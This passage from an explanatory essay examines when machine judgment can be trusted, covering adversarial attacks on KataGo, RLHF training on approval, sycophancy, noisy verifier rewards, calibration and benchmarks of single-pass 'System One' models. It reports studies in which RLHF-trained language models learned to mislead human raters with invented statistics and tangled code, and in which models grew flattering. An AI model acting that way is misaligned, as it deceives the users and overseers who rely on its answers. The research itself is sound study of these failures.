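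The network played against deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish. In ordinary chess it came third out of six players. Its rating implies that it would score about 77% against the second-weakest Stockfish, but only about 47% in Chess960. In Horde it came last, though it won 107 of its 500 games.

Against people and other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was about the same in Chess960 (1,571) as in ordinary chess (1,550). The researchers suggest that people also rely on patterns and memorised openings, so a random starting position puts them at a disadvantage too. Stockfish calculates its moves the same way from any starting position.

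These results also test Kahneman and Klein's remark that a chess master never meets a genuinely new challenge. Under fixed rules, the network did well with some sets of pieces it had never seen and very badly with others, so learned patterns help much more in some new positions than in others.

### What search repairs and what it inherits

On ordinary positions, search raised KataGo's estimated rating by about 1,760 points at 512 visits. Against the ring attacker, eight times as much search prevented only about 4 losses per 100 games. Even at 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games.

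The first attacker, which made KataGo pass too early, was much easier to stop. It won nearly 100% of games against KataGo without search, but only 15% when KataGo used 8 visits. Its win rate fell partly because it was still predicting KataGo's replies as if KataGo were not searching. After Wang and colleagues corrected this, it won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16.

Search corrected the passing mistake much more easily than the ring mistake because it didn't have to look as far ahead. If KataGo passes too early, the other player can pass and end the game at once, so the search reaches the final score, which comes from the rules rather than the network. A ring may survive for several more moves, and until its capture, the search relies only on the network's evaluations.

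The search averages its evaluations, which makes this worse. Suppose it examines 1,000 positions after a losing move. In 950 of them the ring is still on the board, and the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning. In the other 50 the ring is gone, and the chance is 0%. The average is 94%, so the move still looks excellent. As the search continues, it should visit the opponent's best replies more often and the average should fall, but it may run out of time first. The network's move probabilities can also steer the search away from the moves that would save the ring.

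The number of possible lines of play grows very quickly with each extra move. If there were only five reasonable choices at each turn, looking 6 moves ahead would mean considering about 16,000 lines, and looking 8 moves ahead about 390,000. Wang and colleagues found that the attacker learned to exploit this growth. The traps it used to win took about 6 moves to complete on average against a KataGo with little search, and about 8 against a KataGo with 10 million visits.

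More search might lower the attacker's win rate just by making KataGo less likely to form rings, without improving its judgment. Wang and colleagues therefore tested fixed positions. Their Go expert picked ten games KataGo had lost and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten. With 50,000 it found a winning move in five, and with 500,000 in eight. These games came from an attacker that had trained only against modest amounts of search. In five games won by the stronger attacker, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

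Search therefore repairs a wrong evaluation when it can reach positions that the rules settle or that the network evaluates correctly, and otherwise repeats the network's mistake. This supports the fourth prediction, that search will recover some of the accuracy lost on unfamiliar cases if the knowledge it uses still applies. Search also needs the right goal. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because it searches for checkmate and White has no king, so the researchers had to use a version built for chess variants.

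The chess experiments can't show how much search would have helped the network on unfamiliar boards. Mészáros and colleagues compared the network with Stockfish, which uses search but also differs from it in other ways, instead of adding search to the network.

### Would these mistakes matter in ordinary play?

A defender of KataGo could reply that the ring positions are artificial, because rings are very uncommon in normal games and the program that reliably produces them is a weak player. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo as a training partner since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting its weakness against rings. On this view, the experiments provide little evidence about how far to trust KataGo's judgment in an ordinary game.

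The reply is right about how often the mistake occurs. KataGo's results against strong players are good evidence of its skill in the positions those players usually reach, and the ring attack doesn't change that. But the reply is wrong that only an opponent designed to find such mistakes can expose them.

Go programs also make mistakes in normal games. One of the first tactics beginners learn is the "ladder", a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group as it runs diagonally across the board. Whether the group escapes depends on stones far away. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late, and Wang and colleagues report that programs can misjudge them even with thousands of search visits. Because people had noticed such problems, Wu was able to address them in KataGo by adding a hand-written procedure that checks for ladders and many examples of some complicated openings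 that it had played badly.

Wang and colleagues also found that an earlier KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed its stones at random. The network did far better with only a few visits of search, or when the researchers stopped it from passing early, so the cause was probably the same scoring mistake as before. The random program wasn't designed to exploit a weakness, but it played so badly that its games looked nothing like the ones KataGo had learned from.

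How much the rare mistakes matter depends on who chooses the cases. Someone who uses KataGo to review games with friends will hardly ever see a ring. A player who wants to beat it can create one in every game, and the researcher who won 14 out of 15 games had studied game records first. Similarly, a spam filter's accuracy on last year's mail won't show how it performs against senders who keep changing a message until it gets through.

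## Experiments that change the feedback a model learns from

Go and chess programs learn from nearly perfect feedback, so their mistakes are weak evidence about Kahneman and Klein's second condition. A more direct test keeps the task the same and changes the feedback. Researchers can do this by training copies of a language model on different rewards and giving all the copies the same questions. They can't rerun a doctor's career with better feedback and compare the two.

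### Training on approval

Companies usually train language models on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether this makes answers better or only makes them look better. They used two tasks with known answers:

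- **Reading.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had settled each correct answer.
- **Programming.** The model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program was correct if it passed all the official tests, about 34 per problem.

The training reward was automatic and meant to imitate a busy human rater. For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two models' answers. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

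Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged answers the model gave before and after the training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

| | Reading, reward from similar arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers that raters approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
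| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. After the model was trained on the first reward, the raters judged its reading answers less accurately than chance. They spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being lazy.

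The trained models produced more convincing mistakes. They invented statistics to support wrong answers and argued one side consistently, whereas the earlier model's arguments had contradicted themselves. Their programs were more tangled, so raters relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its rater easily caught the mistake.

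### What the raters and the model could see

The reading half of this study has a serious problem. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training code cut each story off after a few hundred words. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged that the shortened text couldn't settle the question in 86–88% of cases. The reward models never saw the story. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

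They then gave the full story to both the model and the Chatbot Arena reward model, switched to a newer language model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was close to chance.

The original researchers defended the design in a reply published with the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They said that people with limited time can't check a long article either, so a reward model that doesn't see the story is realistic. They added that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

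The reading experiment violated both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions because cutting the stories removed the valid cues. A model that can't find the right answer can only learn to win the judge's approval. The repaired version suggests that approval can teach correct answers when the judge sees the evidence, but it covers only one of the two reading rewards, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human ratings.

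The programming result is more reliable because the model saw most problems in full. But training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

### Learning to agree with the user

Raters who have seen all the evidence can still reward the wrong thing, because people like answers that agree with them. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree at the expense of the truth "sycophancy". *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises the main evidence, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues' analysis of rating data published by the AI company Anthropic. Human raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and training on predicted preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the model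 had become too flattering to be reliable.

Training can turn raters' mild preference into a model's fixed habit. Suppose users state a mistaken belief, and raters prefer the answer that agrees with it 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score agreement slightly higher than correction. Because the language model is trained to maximize that score, it may end up agreeing almost every time.

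*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can fix this, because the problem lies in the kind of signal. That is true of more ratings of the same kind, which would only measure the 60% more precisely. But developers can also change the training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a method that stops agreement from rising and otherwise changes the trained model as little as possible. It also notes that researchers often can't tell whether the increase comes from the learned reward, the training algorithm or both.

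The raters in these cases create what Hogarth calls a wicked environment. The model gets prompt and plentiful feedback, but learns from it what people like to read.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can give the reward by running tests or comparing an answer with a known solution, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a small comparison of this sort, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on the true answers for the reading task and on all the official tests for the programming task. Correctness rose, and the models' wrong answers misled raters much less than after training on approval. This is close to a direct test of the second condition, because only the feedback changed. The critique doesn't discuss this run. If the run used the same shortened stories, the reading result is hard to explain, so the programming result is stronger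 evidence.

A common training method compares a model's answers to the same problem. The model writes, say, eight programs, and a checker scores them. Training then makes the programs with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

### How much corruption can training absorb?

Checkers make mistakes too. An answer key may be wrong, or a program may reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 374 short programming problems. They deliberately corrupted the reward by reversing, with a set probability, all the test results for a group of programs. They then tested the model on 90 other problems with accurate checks.

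The untrained model scored 0.487, and training on accurate rewards raised this to 0.890. When the rewards were reversed in up to 20% of groups, the score stayed within 1 point (0.01) of 0.890. It was about 2 points lower at 30%, and much lower at 40% and above. The margins of error are wide, so the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

Reversing a group's results makes the bad programs look good, so training moves the model by the same amount in the wrong direction. If this happens with probability p, the average movement is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the correct one. That is 60% of the correct movement when 20% of groups are reversed, 40% when 30% are, and zero when half are. The model therefore still learns, because random errors slow learning more than they mislead it, at least until they affect nearly half the groups.

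This argument holds only if the errors are random. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so a problem graded wrongly once could be graded correctly the next time. An error in an answer key is the same every time, so the model can learn it.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied errors of this second sort. Earlier researchers had reported that a model trained only on wrong answers to mathematics problems did almost as well as one trained on right answers. Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of the "wrong" answers were in fact correct. After removing them, they measured a loss of 8.5 to 10 points on three sets of problems. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the right format worked about as well as training it on the wrong answers. Some of the gains credited to noisy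 rewards may therefore have come from learning the format.

The loss was smaller when fewer answers were wrong, falling to 1.5% when one in ten was wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) likewise found that most models did nearly as well as normal when up to 30% of the answer key was wrong, even though each wrong answer was the model's own most common mistake.

Real errors can be much more frequent than that. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples from a popular dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected them by hand. Models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected set.

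If developers know how often a checker errs, they can adjust the reward. Suppose it passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, the rates used in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). One correction subtracts 0.1 from the reward and divides the result by 0.7 (1 − 0.1 − 0.2), so a pass gives a reward of 1.29 and a fail gives −0.14. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1, for a right answer and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, or about 0, for a wrong one. These are the rewards a perfect checker would give. The correction worked well with artificial errors. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar one when an AI judge decides whether a program has finished a task on a computer.

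Zhu and Kang found that correcting the average reward across all answers barely helped when half the answers were wrong and the errors depended on the question. The model can still learn which wrong answers pass.

AI judges also make errors that depend on the answer. Plesner and colleagues replaced the programming tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score during training was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with real tests. Even 0.704 is far better than the score without training, but each figure comes from a single run.

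None of these experiments delays the reward, so they can't test the prediction that slow feedback does little harm when somebody has recorded the outcomes. They also used small models, mostly with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and the tolerable level of error may differ for larger ones.

### Why rewarding correct answers produces certainty

Accurate feedback can still teach a model the wrong level of confidence. Suppose it rains on 70% of days that look like today, and a model gives rain a probability of q. The training program samples a forecast from the model's probabilities, checks it against the weather, and makes that forecast more or less likely depending on the reward.

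Suppose a day has a 70% chance of rain and the model forecasts rain with probability q. If the reward is 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one, training raises the model's expected accuracy, which is 0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest when q is 1, so the model ends up forecasting rain with certainty on days that have a 30% chance of staying dry.

Ding and colleagues analyse a different reward in their report on Bongard, the open System One model. The model earns 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability it gave the forecast it picked. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 and the model gives rain a probability of q. If q is 0.9, a forecast of rain earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average and a forecast of dry weather earns 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, so training lowers q. If q is 0.5, the signs reverse and training raises q. At 0.7 both forecasts earn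 zero on average, and q stays there.

The general version is:

E[(C − q_A) ∇log q_A] = Σₐ (pₐ − qₐ) ∇qₐ = −½ ∇ Σₐ (qₐ − pₐ)²

- **A** is the outcome the program picked, and **C** is 1 if it matches what happened and 0 if it doesn't.
- **pₐ** is the true probability of outcome a, and **qₐ** is the model's probability.
- **∇** is the gradient, the change in the network's parameters that would most quickly increase whatever follows it.
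- **E** is the average over the picks and the outcomes.

The program picks outcome a with probability qₐ, and its average reward for that pick is pₐ − qₐ. Since qₐ∇log qₐ equals ∇qₐ, this gives the middle expression. That expression is proportional to the negative gradient of the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, so training shrinks this distance, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the reward didn't subtract qₐ, the middle expression would be Σₐ pₐ ∇qₐ, the gradient of accuracy, which is highest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely outcome.

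The derivation holds the subtracted probability fixed while working out each update. A program that instead maximised the average reward would settle at 60% in the rain example, because it could earn a little more by spreading out its probabilities.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) seems to contradict Ding and colleagues, since it finds that a reward for correctness alone favours neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. But it considers models that state their confidence separately from the answer, and a reward that ignores the stated confidence neither inflates nor corrects it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proves that when a penalty for misjudged confidence is added, stating the true success rate earns the most reward only if the penalty is a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score.

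Training by groups can make a model overconfident even with a proper score, because the usual method divides each group's rewards by how much they vary. For example, if the true chance of rain is 70%, forecasts of 60% and 80% have the same Brier score on average. The 80% forecast is better by 0.12 if it rains and worse by 0.28 if it stays dry, and these differences balance because 0.7 × 0.12 and 0.3 × 0.28 are both 0.084. Dividing by the variation makes every win count the same, which favours the 80% forecast because it wins on 70% of days. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found this overconfidence in simulations, and Ding and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

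### What Bongard learned from outcomes

Ding and colleagues trained Bongard using 29 simulated environments, including games, business simulations and computer tasks. From each situation, a program tried every legal action and either calculated the probability of each outcome exactly or played on to see how often each one followed. They trained the model directly on these probabilities with a proper scoring rule. They didn't use the reward they analysed because picking one forecast at a time is useful only when the feedback is limited to whether that forecast was right.

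Bongard's training data gave the model much better feedback than most human experts get, because it included the results of every possible action, not only the one taken. Delayed feedback was not a problem either, because the program attached the eventual outcome to each action before the model learned from it.

Bongard's accuracy on a fixed set of 16,992 questions about the simulated environments rose from 50.6% to 64.8% during this stage of training, and its Brier score improved from 0.482 to 0.289. These are the developers' own results on questions from their own environments. The same stage also included more practice on labelled examples, and the report describes no comparison run without the outcomes. The gain fits the second condition, but part of it may have come from the extra practice.

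The previous stage trained the model to give consistent answers when a question was reworded. Accuracy on reworded questions rose from 75.7% to 85.9%, but the expected calibration error on outside questions worsened from 0.12 to 0.15. After the training on outcomes, calibration error on outside development questions was still 0.141. Ding and colleagues reduced it to 0.030 with a separate correction that made the model less confident. Learning accurate probabilities in the simulations evidently wasn't enough to make the model's confidence reliable elsewhere.

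### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Many important judgments, such as whether a legal argument is sound or a business plan is wise, cannot be checked quickly. Developers would like the skill that models learn on checkable tasks to carry over to these judgments.

Bongard's results are somewhat encouraging. After training on outcomes, accuracy also rose on questions that this stage had not used: from 34.9% to 50.5% on 109 hard decisions, from 45.2% to 73.9% on 199 others, and from 56.2% to 62.5% on 600 choices between a cheap model and a strong one. The first two sets are the developers' own. Ding and colleagues also say they haven't directly tested how well the model judges consequences in unfamiliar environments.

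Skills learned on checkable tasks could also plausibly carry over to uncheckable ones, since uncheckable tasks have checkable parts. In a legal memo, for example, a reader can check whether the cited cases exist and whether the deadlines are correct. A model that has learned to track many conditions through a long program might do the same with a contract.

The case against starts from fractionated expertise, since a model that learns to calculate deadlines gets no feedback on whether the memo's argument is good. Wen and colleagues' small comparison is the closest thing to a test of this. In the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, not on the argument for it. The choices improved, but the arguments remained unconvincing and raters often marked themselves unsure, although this was one small model on one task. In the programming task, where the tests covered the whole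 answer, raters became more confident and better calibrated.

Developers could instead create a reward for the task whose answers can't be checked. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* tried rewarding a model for being sure of its answer, and for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. With long training, rewarding certainty made performance collapse. When the model was rewarded for agreement, its reward jumped and then its performance dropped. A separate AI judge with a list of criteria is more promising, and companies already use such judges for finance and law. But the difference between Plesner and colleagues' two judges suggests that the model's skill depends heavily on the judge's quality.

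Measuring carry-over is hard for the same reason. If people with little time rate the legal memos, approval may rise while quality stays the same, as it did with Wen and colleagues' programs. Researchers can avoid this by choosing tasks with known answers and using those answers only for the final test. They can then see whether skill carries over to tasks nobody has checked yet, but they can't learn much about questions on which careful experts would still disagree after unlimited time.

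## Benchmarks of models that judge without reasoning first

Companies now sell models that make judgments in a single pass. TypeSafe AI introduced its System One model, Jev, in September 2026, and other companies released dozens of similar models within weeks. These models are a useful test of Kahneman and Klein's conditions because they can't reason through a case before answering, and independent researchers have already asked them hundreds of thousands of questions.

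### How a System One model answers

A program sends the model a "state", which is the material to judge, together with questions of three types:

- **Choice.** The model gives a probability for each of up to 255 options.
- **Score.** It gives a probability for each level of a scale with 2 to 10 levels.
- **Noul.** This is TypeSafe's name for a yes-or-no question, and the model gives the probability of "yes".

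An online shop could send a customer's email to a model and ask which department should handle it, how urgent it is and whether the customer is angry. The shop's software then acts on the numbers the model returns, for example by passing the email to a person if the model is less than 80% sure of the department. The model writes no explanation that someone could check for mistakes, so the shop needs accurate probabilities as well as accurate answers.

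Ordinary language models can answer in the same way. Researchers label the options A, B and so on, ask for only a letter, and read the model's probabilities for the next word. If the model gives 60% to A, 20% to B and 20% to all other words, they rescale A and B to 75% and 25%.

TypeSafe AI hasn't published Jev's size, design or training data, so researchers can't check directly whether a test case resembles the cases Jev learned from.

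### What Jev judges well and badly

Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, tested Jev on 37 public datasets. The team, based mainly at the University of Bonn, wrote one set of questions for each dataset, tried it on 20 examples, and then left it unchanged. The test took 346,009 requests and cost less than $10. These are some of the results:

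| Task | Options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC) | 3 to 5 | 98.8% |
| Is a film review positive? (IMDB) | 2 | 96.5% |
| Is a sentence from a review positive? (SST-2) | 2 | 96.4% |
| What probably happens next in a scene? (HellaSwag) | 4 | 95.5% |
| What does a customer want? (CLINC150) | 151 | 89.5% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (AfriXNLI, 18 languages) | 3 | 64.0% |
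| Which emotion does a message express? (Emotion) | 6 | 58.5% |

Jev does best when the answer depends on the gist of a short text in a widely spoken language. The emotion dataset is different because its labels come from the hashtags people attached to their messages. If someone adds a cheerful hashtag to a sarcastic complaint, the label is wrong, and a model that reads the complaint correctly is marked as incorrect.

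Jev's 64.0% score on AfriXNLI overstates its skill in African languages, because the dataset also includes English (90.5%) and French (82.7%). Scores for the 16 African languages range from 33.8%, about what guessing would give, to 70.3%. If each language has the same number of questions, their average is about 61%. In reading comprehension, Jev answered 97.2% of the English questions correctly, but only 37.4% of those in Nigerian Fulfulde, where guessing would give 25%.

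The customer-request dataset also tests whether a model recognizes requests it can't handle. Some requests fit none of the 150 listed purposes, and the correct answer for these is the "out of scope" option. Jev chose it for 77.6% of these requests, and was right 94.1% of the time when it did. The other 5.9% were ordinary requests that it wrongly rejected.

Jev did badly at judging whether clauses in German consumer contracts were legally void. Given one void and one valid clause, it rated the void one more likely to be void only about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lawyers can often settle such cases by applying a rule step by step, so a clause may contain enough information to decide the case even when a quick reading doesn't reveal the answer.

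### One rule in different words

Most public datasets have been online for years, so a model may have seen the questions during training. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Typedbench*, avoid this by generating new cases with a program. A rule stated in the question determines each correct answer, so few labels are open to doubt. Their own check found that the rule left the answer open for 20 of the 300 items in one part of the benchmark, on harmful or manipulative messages to an AI model, but it found no wrong labels in a sample of support tickets. Their main test uses support tickets, and asks for a priority from 0 to 4:

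1. Start with 0 if the customer only asks a question, 1 if the customer wants something done, or 2 if the customer can't use the product or money is at stake.
2. Add 1 if the customer is angry.
3. Add 1 if the customer has a "gold" or "enterprise" account.
4. If the total is more than 4, use 4.

One enterprise customer asks to change an email address, says the account still works, and demands that someone escalate the request "NOW". The priority is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

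Sharma and colleagues stated this rule in six fair wordings and gave Jev the same 500 tickets with each. Its accuracy ranged from 70.8% to 94.6%, with a median of 87.4%. Wordings designed to mislead lowered it further. One of these gave the rule but added that most tickets are routine and that 1 is the typical answer.

The tickets and the rule never changed, so the environment was equally valid under every wording. Jev often failed to use the information it had, usually by rating ordinary requests as slightly too urgent. It was never off by more than one level. The spread in scores also means that a score from a single wording may be well above or below what another wording would give. The Bonn study has only one wording for each dataset.

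Goldberg found that clinicians lost accuracy by weighing the same evidence differently from case to case. Models show a similar inconsistency when a question is reworded, and averaging a model's answers over several wordings might improve accuracy, as averaging the clinicians' ratings did.

A small, older language model called DistilBERT got every ticket right after Sharma and colleagues trained it on about 6,000 other tickets from the same program. It read only the ticket, so the wording of the question couldn't affect it. Two open System One models with a similar design but without this training scored 34% and 38%, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common priority. DistilBERT's score shows that the tickets contained everything needed to answer, and that training on similar, correctly labeled tickets was enough to learn the rule. But the test tickets closely resembled the training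 tickets, so the score doesn't show that DistilBERT could handle real customers.

### Separating poor calibration from bad luck

Even a perfectly calibrated model will seem slightly miscalibrated in a small test. Suppose it gives 50 answers with 80% confidence. On average it will get 40 right, but luck might make it 37 or 43. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy is about 4.5 percentage points. With 500 answers, the gap is about 1.4 points.

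Sharma and colleagues measure this effect before deciding whether a model is miscalibrated:

1. They record the model's confidence in each answer.
2. They pretend that these confidences are exactly right, and have a computer mark each answer right or wrong at random. An answer with 80% confidence has an 80% chance of counting as right.
3. They calculate the expected calibration error of these made-up results.
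4. They repeat this 200 times and take the average, which is the error that a perfectly calibrated model would show by luck.
5. They divide the model's real calibration error by this average.

A well-calibrated model scores about 1, though luck can raise its score to about 1.5. Jev scored 2.2 on ticket priority and 4.3 on whether an email was a phishing attack. Almost every combination of model and question scored above 1.

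Jev's confidence was too low on all six questions in the main test. This causes problems when software acts on its probabilities. If missing a phishing email is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag any email with more than a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being an attack. Jev gave nearly all legitimate emails a higher probability than that, so this policy would flag 498 of the 500 test emails. Jev's yes-or-no answers, by contrast, were about 98% accurate.

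In the Bonn study, by contrast, Jev was overconfident on multiple-choice questions. Its average confidence was higher than its accuracy on 20 of 22 datasets, although the calibration error over all 279,925 answers was only 2.8 points. On single yes-or-no questions, Jev was slightly underconfident in this study too. The type of test may explain part of the difference. A model that gets every answer right cannot be overconfident, and Jev got all or nearly all answers right on most of Sharma and colleagues' questions. Public datasets contain ambiguous cases and wrong labels, which lower a model's measured accuracy without lowering its confidence.

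Sharma and colleagues also removed the line stating the type of account from each ticket. Two neighbouring priorities then fitted the ticket equally well, so an ideal model would give each 50%. Jev gave its top answer 89% on average. The open Kev models, which also answer in one pass, gave theirs between 28% and 51%. The lower end of that range is probably due to the smaller Kev models being unsure of priorities in general, but the larger ones did divide their probability between the two levels. Jev's confidence came from something other than the evidence in the ticket, much as a consistent story makes people too sure of a judgment.

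### Judging with and without reasoning

Developers often use language models as judges, for example to choose the better of two answers to a user's question. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared 14 System One models with general models that either answered immediately or reasoned first:

| Judge | Which answer is correct? (JudgeBench) | Which follows the instructions? (LLMBar) | Which of four is best? (RewardBench 2) |
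|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 87.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |

Jev was about as accurate as GPT-5.6 when both answered immediately. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's accuracy by almost 9 points when judging correctness, but by less than 2 when judging whether answers followed instructions. A judge may be able to see at a glance that an answer ignored a request for three short paragraphs, but it may have to solve a maths problem to know which of two solutions is right.

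Comparing two large commercial models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because they also differ in size and training. Subramanian instead compared Kev-4B, an open System One model, with Qwen3.5-4B, a general model of the same size and family. On correctness, Kev scored 66.6%, while Qwen scored 65.6% when it answered immediately and 84.0% when it could reason first. With reasoning, it took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev. In many cases Qwen used up its reasoning allowance and had to answer at once, so a longer allowance might have raised its score.

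Models that judge without reasoning first can benefit from reasoning another model has done in advance. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one reference answer to each question and asked the System One models whether each response agreed with it, which raised Jev's accuracy on correctness to 91.4%. To pick the best of 16 responses, one reference answer and 16 calls to Jev cost about half a cent, while GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost about 8 cents for a similar accuracy. The chess network similarly benefited from the looking ahead Stockfish had already done. But a reference lowered Jev's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 81.7% to 75.4%, perhaps because a good answer there doesn't have to match one particular text.

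These figures come from a single run by one researcher at Scale AI, and most of the tests have only 300 to 400 items. A difference of two or three points could be chance, but the gains on correctness from reasoning are too large to be chance.

The Bonn study tested Jev on FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses slippery ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Because any move can slip to either side, the safest choice is often to walk along a wall or push against it. Jev moved towards the goal in all but 2 of 4,354 decisions, even though the best move led away from it about half the time. When Deußer and colleagues listed the squares where each move could end, the problem largely disappeared. Jev could choose between known consequences but didn't work them out from the rules. Klein's fire commanders worked out the consequences of an action by imagining it before they ordered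 it.

Jev, judging in a single pass, also mostly failed to use immediate feedback on its own actions. In a game where a player moves around a room by following written instructions, it chose the best action 52% of the time on the first step but only 7% of the time by the seventh. It kept walking into objects and walls, although the request recorded that the previous attempts had changed nothing.

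Reasoning before answering doesn't always make a model more accurate. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models. Writing out the steps helped a great deal with mathematics and logic, but much less with other kinds of question. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where it lowers accuracy, using tasks on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words, such as recognising faces or sensing which strings of letters follow a hidden pattern. In the most extreme case, a reasoning model was 36 percentage points less accurate than a different model that answered directly.

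Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may reason better. But the cases where reasoning hurt resemble the experiment in which experienced dermatologists did worse after reading a list of a patient's visible signs. When a judge has learned a pattern that is hard to describe, reasoning in words can draw attention to the features that are easiest to name.

*OmniDecisionBench* (2026) extends the comparison to images, with 45 datasets of photographs, charts, documents and puzzles. Its two general models also answered without reasoning, so it can't show what reasoning adds. Jev and two other System One models were a few points more accurate than the general models at choosing among options. The general models were much better at marking where an object was in a picture, scoring 87% and 83% against Jev's 74%. All five models scored close to chance on a set of abstract visual puzzles.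 Reasoning might help there, but so might more skill at reading the images.

### Does confidence fall on unfamiliar cases?

A single-pass model's confidence is useful if it drops when the answer is likely to be wrong, and on familiar kinds of task it often does. When Deußer and colleagues kept only the half of Jev's answers with the highest confidence, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3% on banking requests and from 81.5% to 98.2% on sorting texts by topic in 205 languages.

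Subramanian used the first judge's confidence to decide which cases to send to Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge. When the first judge was Jev or a similar open model, sending 17% of the instruction-following cases gave the same accuracy as sending them all. Confidence was less useful on the correctness cases, where reasoning mattered most. Sending 60% of those still left accuracy about 2 points below that of sending them all.

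Researchers have worried about this for years. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that newer, larger networks were often overconfident even on familiar data, and that a simple correction called temperature scaling worked well there. A network produces a score for each option and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the scores by one number, T:

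pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the score for option k, pₖ is its probability, and the sum runs over all the options. With two options and a T of 2, 90% confidence becomes 75%. A T below 1 makes the model more confident.

The correction applies the same T to every case. The bilingual spam filter gave 90% confidence to every answer, so no value of T can correct its confidence to both 95% for English messages and 60% for French ones. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this problem on increasingly distorted images. Calibration got worse as the distortion increased, and the models that were best calibrated on ordinary images were not always the best calibrated on distorted ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best.

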